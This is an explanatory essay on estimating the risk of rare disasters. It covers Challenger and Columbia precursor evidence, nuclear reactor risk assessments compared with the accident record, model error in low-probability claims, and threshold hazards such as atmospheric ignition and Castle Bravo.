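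Before Challenger's last flight, NASA officials noted that erosion of a booster O-ring had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads and flaws in a structure that behaves as designed under the expected load. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody knew why some flights had deep erosion and others none, so NASA could not rule out erosion three times worse on the next flight. NASA's formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve.

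The disagreement becomes clearer if we split the risk in two:

P(loss through a seal) = P(seal damage) × P(loss, given damage)

Engineers had examined the recovered boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster and found damaged O-rings on 7, or about 30%. For the risk of disaster from ring damage to be as low as the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, damage had to lead to disaster less than once in 30,000 times. The engineers' overall figure of 1 in 100 required only about 1 in 30. Seven safe flights with damaged rings are compatible with damage leading to disaster up to 35% of the time. The managers therefore needed a very good physical reason to believe that a burned seal was almost harmless, and the flight record couldn't provide one.

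Feynman used precursors in the same way to estimate the risk from the shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands or in early use, and 13 of those failures came in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, this implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting any known problems. NASA management's figure for the engines was again 1 in 100,000.

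The engine record also depended on what counted as a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed one. NASA had found many cracked blades, but some people argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. This left the cracks out of the failure record, even though they were precursors to fracture.

### Cold weather

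The evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast for the morning was 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest joint on any earlier launch had been 53°F, and that shuttle had returned with two damaged rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. Some wanted to wait for at least 53°F, but according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol described the temperature data as inconclusive.

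Anyone who looked only at the seven flights with O-ring damage before Challenger would have seen no clear link between temperature and damage. Those flights had joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and the warmest had as many damaged rings as the coldest. But the 16 flights without damage all had joint temperatures of 66°F or higher, so the full record shows that damage was more common in the cold.

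| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Rings damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 1 in 253. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, since it's easy to pick the dividing line after seeing the data.)

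Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed this record in 1989. Their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, reports that a plot of only the damaged flights played an important role in the discussion that evening. The Rogers Commission found that the undamaged flights were left out because people thought they contributed no information. Simonoff's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999) says instead that two Thiokol employees made the seven-flight plot later, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts used that evening were even less informative. In both accounts, nobody compared damaged and undamaged flights by temperature before the launch.

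Simonoff makes that comparison with a logistic regression, a standard way to model how a probability changes with some other quantity. If p is the chance that any one primary ring is damaged and T is the temperature in °F, the fitted model is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156T

Each 1°F drop in temperature raises the odds of damage by about 12%. The chance of damage per ring is 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. Simonoff estimates 96% at 31°F because he excludes the damaged flight at 75°F as an outlier. He has some reason to, since that flight's rings had suffered blow-by but no erosion. But excluding the point that most contradicts a trend always strengthens the trend, so 82% is the safer estimate.

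Damage is not disaster, so the estimate needs more steps. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* works through them for a single joint, as an illustration of how NASA could have used its data:

1. The chance that the primary ring erodes at 31°F is 95%.
2. If it erodes, the chance that gas also blows past it is 7 in 24, or 29%. In the joints at issue, blow-by had occurred in only 1.5% of cases without erosion, so erosion was a real step towards a leak.
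3. If both happen, the chance that the backup ring erodes too is 2 in 7, also 29%.
4. If the backup ring erodes, it may or may not fail. It had never failed, so the flights gave no estimate.

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 8% per joint. If the shuttle's six joints failed independently, the chance of losing the shuttle would be about 21% if an eroded backup ring failed half the time, and about 5% if it failed one time in ten. Dalal and his co-authors estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

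These figures are imprecise. The forecast temperature was 22 degrees below that of any earlier launch, and the Committee's 90% interval for the first step alone runs from about 50% to 100%. But even the lowest estimate is far above 1 in 100,000. The best evidence of danger in cold weather turned out to come from the 16 undamaged flights, although merely counting them had given poor evidence of safety.

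### Foam strikes

The shuttle's large external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam to keep ice from forming. Pieces of foam could break off and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them, so the design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris. The tank shed debris anyway, and after the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

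The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. On average, an orbiter returned with 143 pits in its tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the orbiter joined the tank. The ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10%.

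NASA treated the first known loss of foam from this ramp, in 1983, as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight. Managers declared it resolved because workers had repaired the tiles, although the paperwork mentioned no fix to the foam. Over the years, staff came to regard foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, to be repaired between flights. In 1992, a piece from the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage yet. One NASA office called this an accepted risk, while another said it wasn't a safety issue.

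In October 2002, a piece of foam about 30 centimetres long broke off the ramp and hit one of the boosters. It was the first known foam loss from the ramp that managers didn't classify as an anomaly. They asked for an analysis of the cause, but eventually let its deadline slip until after the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's. At a review on 31 October, a presenter used a slide to argue that foam had not endangered an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp.

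This inference has the same weakness as the argument from burned seals. With no serious damage in 112 flights, the upper bound on the risk is 2.6% per flight, which is not reassuring. The three known ramp losses on the slide put an upper bound of 63% on the chance that such a loss destroys the orbiter. Investigators later found two more losses in old images. Adding these and the October loss lowers the bound to 39%.

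NASA's safety office also told the review that there was a 99% chance of no foam loss from that area on the next flight. The Board called the calculation a sleight of hand. It covered only the 61 flights since the last loss NASA knew of, and so excluded three earlier losses. It counted the right ramp, which nobody had seen shed foam, along with the left. It also treated flights without usable images as if they had lost no foam. The Board put the chance of no loss at about 90%.

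Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left ramp struck the front edge of its left wing. Engineers were concerned, but managers declined to request images of the wing from orbit. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA had reacted differently in 1988, when debris hit Atlantis and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The orbiter landed with 707 marks and one tile missing. That tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

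### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how deviations from safety protocols "become ingrained in organizations".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the same sequence in both accidents. Engineers found damage that the design should have prevented, analysed it and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, which set a precedent. The next case of damage seemed to confirm the analysis because it fell within what engineers had seen before. Each worse case widened the range of what they considered normal. Several clean flights often followed a damaged one, which made the damage look less urgent. Almost every mission also had other faults, so one more didn't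 stand out. *System Effects*, a later essay by Vaughan, stresses that each decision to launch made sense to the people who made it.

NASA's mistake resembles the turkey problem, but unlike the turkey, NASA had a warning. A burned seal is direct evidence that a barrier is failing, and NASA's managers reclassified that evidence.

Other accounts place more blame on individuals. *Power to Explore* summarises the Rogers Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous but failed to tell senior officials. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared was groupthink, in which members of a group censor their own doubts and dismiss outsiders. Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or barely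 communicated with their engineers. He compared launching with known seal damage to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

The Board rejected the roulette comparison as hindsight. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's staff believed their analysis had shown that the damage was tolerable. The Board's view isn't independent support for Vaughan's account, however, because she worked on its investigation. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the relevant chapter.

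Her theory explains the years of foam strikes better than it explains the night before Challenger's launch. The Board found no written record of growing alarm about foam, whereas Thiokol's engineers had recognised the danger from the seals and argued for a delay. The failure that night lay with the managers who overruled them.

Normalization wasn't inevitable at NASA either. Feynman praised the group that checked the shuttle's flight software, where a separate team tested each release as a suspicious customer would. These testers had found only about six errors in all, and the group took each one very seriously and studied its origin, even though none had harmed anyone.

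### How much near misses can show

Hindsight is still a fair objection to using precursors as warnings. Shuttles returned with many kinds of damage, and NASA would never have flown if it had stopped for every anomaly. Most kinds of damage never killed anyone, and after an accident it is easy to pick out the kind that did. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that foam kept coming off the tank after 2003 with only minor consequences.

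NASA did suspend launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that had an obvious connection to losing a mission. The seal and foam problems deserved the same treatment because each could plausibly have led to disaster, and nobody understood why the damage had stopped where it did. NASA could also have tested the next step toward disaster on the ground. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before the accident, NASA had never tested what would happen if foam from the ramp hit the front edge of a wing.

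A record of precursors can also be incomplete or biased. Five of the seven known losses from the ramp occurred on Columbia's flights, so the Board at first suspected that NASA had missed a trend. It concluded that the likely reason was Columbia's cameras, which had photographed the ramp on 26 of its 28 flights, compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery. This explains much of the imbalance, but perhaps not all. If losses were equally likely on every flight with good images, Columbia would have at least five of the seven only about 5% of the time.

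Analysts can also take a precursor seriously but misjudge how it could lead to disaster. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recounts that after Challenger, NASA's safety office and some astronauts told the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that the tiles worried them. In 1990, she and Paul Fishback multiplied the chances of losing a tile, losing its neighbours, heat burning through and a critical system failing. They estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. The study identified a real danger and showed NASA which tiles mattered most. But the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, which the study didn't cover. An orbiter had returned in 1992 with two gouges in such a panel, and NASA had attributed them to debris in orbit.

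NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5% of flights. Engineers changed the shuttle after each accident, so this average isn't a precise estimate of the risk on any particular flight. With so few losses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 5%. The record is still easily enough to decide between the two estimates that Feynman compared. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

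## Have reactor accidents been more frequent than the calculations predicted?

NASA's managers had no detailed calculation behind their figure of 1 in 100,000. The nuclear industry did calculate its risks, because it had too few accidents to estimate them from experience, but American officials had started with a guess. In 1957, a government study known as WASH-740 described a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

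### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts. An event tree begins with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. The probabilities at each split come from a fault tree, which starts with the system's failure and works back through possible causes, such as a dead motor, a closed valve or an operator's mistake. Analysts add the probabilities of causes that would each be enough to make the system fail (an approximation that works when they are small) and multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must occur together. This lets them estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed.

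The most important systems are the ones that remove heat. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat, so the fuel can melt if it isn't cooled.

In this invented example, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the core melts, the containment building fails to hold the radioactivity 1 time in 10. The table's middle column assumes that the pumps fail independently. The last column adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a fire, disables both pumps.

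| After the pipe bursts | Independent pumps | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 1 in 11 million | 1 in a million |
| Core melts, containment fails | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 9 million |

The shared cause is a tenth as likely as the failure of either pump, yet it makes a melted core 11 times as likely. Engineers call the failure of both pumps from a shared cause a common-cause failure.

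*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) discusses a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of a reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Operators could then no longer keep the pressure low, and their only source of replacement water was a pump meant for the control rods. The pump was too small for the job in the long run, but workers repaired the valves in time.

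### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full calculation of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led a team of about 60 people for three years. American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so by the rule of three, that record could exclude only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study estimated the rate at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, to within a factor of five. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

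The NRC then asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but were sure that its uncertainty was "greatly understated". The study had treated common-cause failures poorly, and the committee wasn't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as reported. These faults would make the estimate too low. Other faults would make it too high, such as using cautious assumptions carried over from regulation and ignoring people's ability to improvise during an accident, as the operators had at Browns Ferry.

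The study's analysis of that fire was falsely precise. It gave a 63% chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner than they did. The analysts had assumed that the valves failed at random, after an average time equal to the five and a half hours observed. Under that assumption, the chance of failure before the average time is 63% whatever the average is, so the figure contained no information about the valves.

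In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress in a statement that the commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. About two months later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and errors by operators, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as important. This revived interest in the method, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Listing the likely ways an accident could happen can evidently be useful even if the estimate of total risk is not trusted.

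The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, also defended the total. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400 was most likely pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, the error was a factor of less than four.

### Counting the accidents

Two larger accidents have happened since. Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in about 1,300. Around 400 reactors have operated since Fukushima, which brings the total to a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The table rounds this to 20,000.

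| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactors that melted in those three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| All reactors with a core melt, including early and partial ones | 11 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 1,000 |

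The last two intervals are too narrow because they treat the three melts at Fukushima as independent. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, by Rose and Sweeting, discusses this problem and whether known accidents are a fair sample of all accidents. The rate also depends on what is counted. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, counts each Fukushima reactor separately, so it has four catastrophic meltdowns where the table's first row has two accidents. The longest lists include many events that nobody would call catastrophes. The list in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, covers early gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France and includes melts that released no radioactive material from the reactor unit.

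If WASH-1400's estimate applied to every reactor, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one core-melt accident on average. The chance of three or more would be about 8%, so the record is worse than expected, but not by enough to refute the estimate. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is five. The case against the study is weaker if Chernobyl is excluded, because the study didn't cover its Soviet design. If light-water reactors, which the study did cover, account for four-fifths of those reactor-years, the chance of at least two accidents among them is 19%. The longest list of accidents gives a very different result. Its 11 melts came from nine separate accidents, and the chance of that many at WASH-1400's rate would be about one in a million.

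Lower estimates fit the record much less well. *General Conclusions* puts typical calculated rates for core melts between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Three accidents are unsurprising at the higher rate, but at the lower rate the chance of three is about 1 in 900. For major accidents, Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, compare a calculated rate of one in a million per reactor-year with an observed rate of about 1 in 10,000. For 400 reactors, the calculated rate means one major accident every 2,500 years, and the observed rate means one every 25 years. If the calculated rate were right, the chance of at least two very large releases by now would be about 1 in 5,000.

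Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by Bayesian methods. He finds that the accident record rules out the industry's calculations with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety between periods and regions. He also takes the debate over who should pay for accidents as a sign that the industry doesn't believe its own figures.

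### The wave at Fukushima

Fukushima was a common-cause failure on a larger scale than Browns Ferry. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008, its own engineers calculated that a great earthquake off that coast could send water up to 15.7 metres, but the company treated this as hypothetical and asked for more study. The 2011 tsunami reached about 14 or 15 metres.

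So the wave wasn't a black swan to everyone at TEPCO. Better data on generators wouldn't have helped much either, because a risk assessment that assumed a 6-metre wave would have treated the generators as separate safeguards, when one flood could disable nearly all of them.

### What the statistical studies find

Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, compiled their own list of accidents because no authoritative public record existed. In five years picked at random, they found a 14% chance of at least one accident at level 7, the top of the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above, or about 3% and 20% per year. These are worldwide historical frequencies and don't account for how many reactors were running.

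Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) asked how much Fukushima should change the estimate. They objected that the standard methods assume accidents are independent, and used a moving average that gives more weight to recent years. With this method, they found that Fukushima multiplied the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by ten. A plain count of major accidents went from two to three, which raises the rate by only half, so nearly all of the tenfold jump comes from the choice of model. An average that gives less weight to old accidents also falls during every long period without one, so the estimate would have been reassuringly low just before the tsunami.

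Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by cost instead. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, including some at mines and fuel factories, and valued each death at $6 million. The rate of events costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then settled at about 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The median cost of these events also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became far fatter, with an α of about 0.55. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events.

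One possible explanation is that new safety measures prevented moderate accidents but not the worst ones. Wheatley and colleagues also suspect that operators began reporting more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without making reactors safer.

They estimate that an accident as costly as Fukushima happens every 75 years on average, and one as costly as Three Mile Island every 15 years, but warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The 75-year estimate depends on a separate, even fatter tail (α = 0.4) fitted to the five largest events, which they think belong to a runaway "dragon-king" regime. Their ordinary power law, with the lower of their two event rates, would give about 180 years instead. The expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

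A later analysis by the same group covered more than 200 accidents and was slightly vaguer. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were "more likely than not once or twice per century". These figures can't be compared directly with a calculated core-melt rate, because most of the accidents didn't melt a core.

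### The industry's replies

Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in risk assessment blame the gap on scope. Many calculations cover only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant, so an analyst who was never asked about tsunamis hasn't made an error by omitting them. That is fair to the analyst, but the public has no other figure for the total risk and will assume the published one is complete.

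The answer also depends on what counts as an accident. WASH-1400 predicted that the most likely core melt would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage beyond the plant. A melt like the one at Three Mile Island, where the containment held nearly all the radioactivity, is therefore no evidence that calculations of public deaths were too low.

The most serious reply is that reactors differ and improve. After Three Mile Island, plants got full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima encouraged designs that can remove heat for long periods without mains or generator power. WASH-1400 itself warned against multiplying its estimate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because those reactors would probably be safer.

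The record supports this reply only weakly. Two of the three major accidents happened in the first 5,000 or so of the 20,000 reactor-years, and one in the 15,000 or so since 1990, so the accident rate seems to have fallen by five-sixths. But even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 16% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first quarter of the reactor-years. If we count melted reactors instead of accidents, the rate seems to have fallen by only half. Fixing the cause of the last accident is also little evidence about the risk from causes that nobody has yet thought of.

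Regulators can learn from near misses as well as accidents. Following the Lewis review, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which examines incidents at American plants. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million. In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Studying precursors supplies far more data than counting meltdowns, but the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail still comes from a model.

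### The chance that the argument is wrong

Estimated accident rates are much lower for new designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that the makers of the EPR, a new reactor design, claim one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years. Few EPRs have run for long, so the claim rests almost entirely on calculation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people shouldn't take such figures at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

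P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a million. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million, which brings the total to about 11 times the claimed risk. The same doubts would raise a claimed risk of 1 in 20,000 by only about a fifth, so model error matters most for the lowest estimates.

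Serious flaws are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

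Long arguments are particularly likely to contain errors. One safety case for a particle collider used about 30 steps to show that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that an error could just as easily mean a lower risk by pointing out that, when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk has far more room to be higher than lower. That is true, but it doesn't show how far the estimate should rise. That depends on the risk if the argument fails, which they admit is the hardest part to estimate. A flaw also need not mean danger, as their own collider example shows. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom's argument about lucky observers exposed a gap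 in its safety case, but their corrected bound of one in a trillion per year was lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues also consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose their method would raise a claimed probability of one in a billion to one in a million, but there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the original figure should stand. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

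Independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them have to fail before the risk is unbounded. In the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They then argued that holes that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge and so have detectable effects in nature. Finally, they argued that even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars ruled out a fast-growing hole.

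For reactors, unlike colliders, the accident record gives at least a rough idea of the risk if the calculation is wrong. Suppose a new design has a claimed core-melt rate of one in a million per reactor-year, but there is a 10% chance that the calculation is badly flawed and the design is no safer than the historical average of 1 in 6,700. The combined estimate is then about 1 in 63,000, which is roughly 16 times the claimed rate but about a ninth of the historical rate.

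## When do past frequencies reveal nothing about a coming threshold?

Unlike reactors, some hazards have no accident record. A threshold hazard is absent or negligible until some quantity passes a critical value, so every observation so far may come from before that point.

Imagine a bridge with an unknown breaking load. Lorries weighing up to 10 tonnes have crossed it 10,000 times, and the next one weighs 20 tonnes. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the chance of collapse per crossing, but only for lorries like the earlier ones. Write c for the breaking load and M for the heaviest load so far. If we ignore wear, then

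P(no collapse so far | c) = 1 if c is above M, and 0 if c is below M

Suppose 10,000 lorries, the heaviest weighing 10 tonnes, have crossed a bridge safely. This record rules out only breaking loads under 10 tonnes. The bridge would have survived every crossing whether its breaking load was 11 tonnes or 500 tonnes, so the likelihood ratio between those two values is 1. The heaviest lorry's crossing alone is as informative about the breaking load as all 10,000 crossings together.

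The risk of the next crossing therefore depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. If she thought every breaking load up to 50 tonnes was equally likely, the next lorry will test 10 of the 40 tonnes that remain in that range, so the chance of collapse is 25%. If her range ran to 200 tonnes, the chance is about 5%. The record barely helps her choose between these ranges, because it had an 80% chance of occurring under the first and a 95% chance under the second.

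A bridge that could carry any load would have the same record. Anyone can imagine a threshold just beyond the current value of any quantity, but the worry about the bridge is reasonable because we know that bridges have breaking loads.

### Chain reactions

Some threshold hazards cause small harms before the threshold, and these can be informative. The simple epidemic model with R new infections per case is an example of a branching process, in which each event triggers R others on average. The first event leads to R events in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the mean size of the whole cluster is

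1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Above R = 1 this sum is infinite, and a chain that doesn't die out early can grow without limit. A chain dies out only if every chain started by its first event also dies out. So if the number of events that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the chance s of unlimited growth from one event satisfies 1 − s = e^(−Rs).

| R | Mean cluster size | Median cluster size | Chance of unlimited growth |
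|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | infinite | 3 | 18% |

Someone who counted thousands of clusters at R = 0.5 would learn very accurately that the average size is 2, but could not tell from that average what happens at R = 1.1. A straight line through the first two rows predicts a mean of 14 there. The change can be hard to see even after R has passed 1. At R = 1.1, the chains that die out average about 11 events, close to the average at 0.9, and there is a 38% chance that the first five chains will all die out.

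But an observer who knows the mechanism can do better by rearranging the formula to estimate R as 1 − 1/(mean cluster size). If a hundred clusters have an average size of 2, the estimate of R is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. If a later hundred average 10, the estimate rises to 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. The theoretical critical value is 1, so the observer has good reason to worry before any chain has run away. The median cluster size hardly changes, so nearly all of this evidence comes from a few large clusters, and an analyst who discarded them as outliers would lose it.

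Collecting the data that would give a warning also takes time. If a disease's reproduction number, R, jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 in one step, there are no clusters at 0.9 to learn from. A bridge gives even less warning, because it doesn't partly collapse under lighter lorries.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so the Manhattan Project's physicists had no frequency data when they asked whether one might destroy the world. They feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. This is a threshold hazard because the reaction spreads only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it.

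The calculation that is now public dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. It goes roughly like this:

1. For the gains, exaggerate the danger. Assume that fast nitrogen nuclei react whenever they hit each other, and that every reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy.
2. For the losses, count the energy that hot electrons radiate away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby.
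3. Compare the two at each temperature. The losses were always larger, although at the highest temperatures the margin was uncomfortably small.
4. Ask whether a bomb could heat enough air in the first place. To keep its energy, the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, far beyond what the bombs of the time could heat to such temperatures. In a region that large, electrons would also lose more energy by colliding with light.

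The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they had ruled out ignition before Trinity, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. Even so, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought during the test that the atmosphere had caught fire.

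Later nuclear tests couldn't have replaced the calculation, because each one showed only that its bomb was below the threshold, if there was one. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons. This result is much more reassuring than a count of safe explosions because it shows how far away the threshold is.

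### Castle Bravo

Physicists have also badly miscalculated nuclear explosions. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons, less than half the actual 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres) and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

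Like Ord and colleagues, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the lithium fuel. The usual explanation, a reaction in lithium-7 (the more common form of the element), is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos computer codes show only a minor contribution from lithium-7. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results for the same problem with their own codes.

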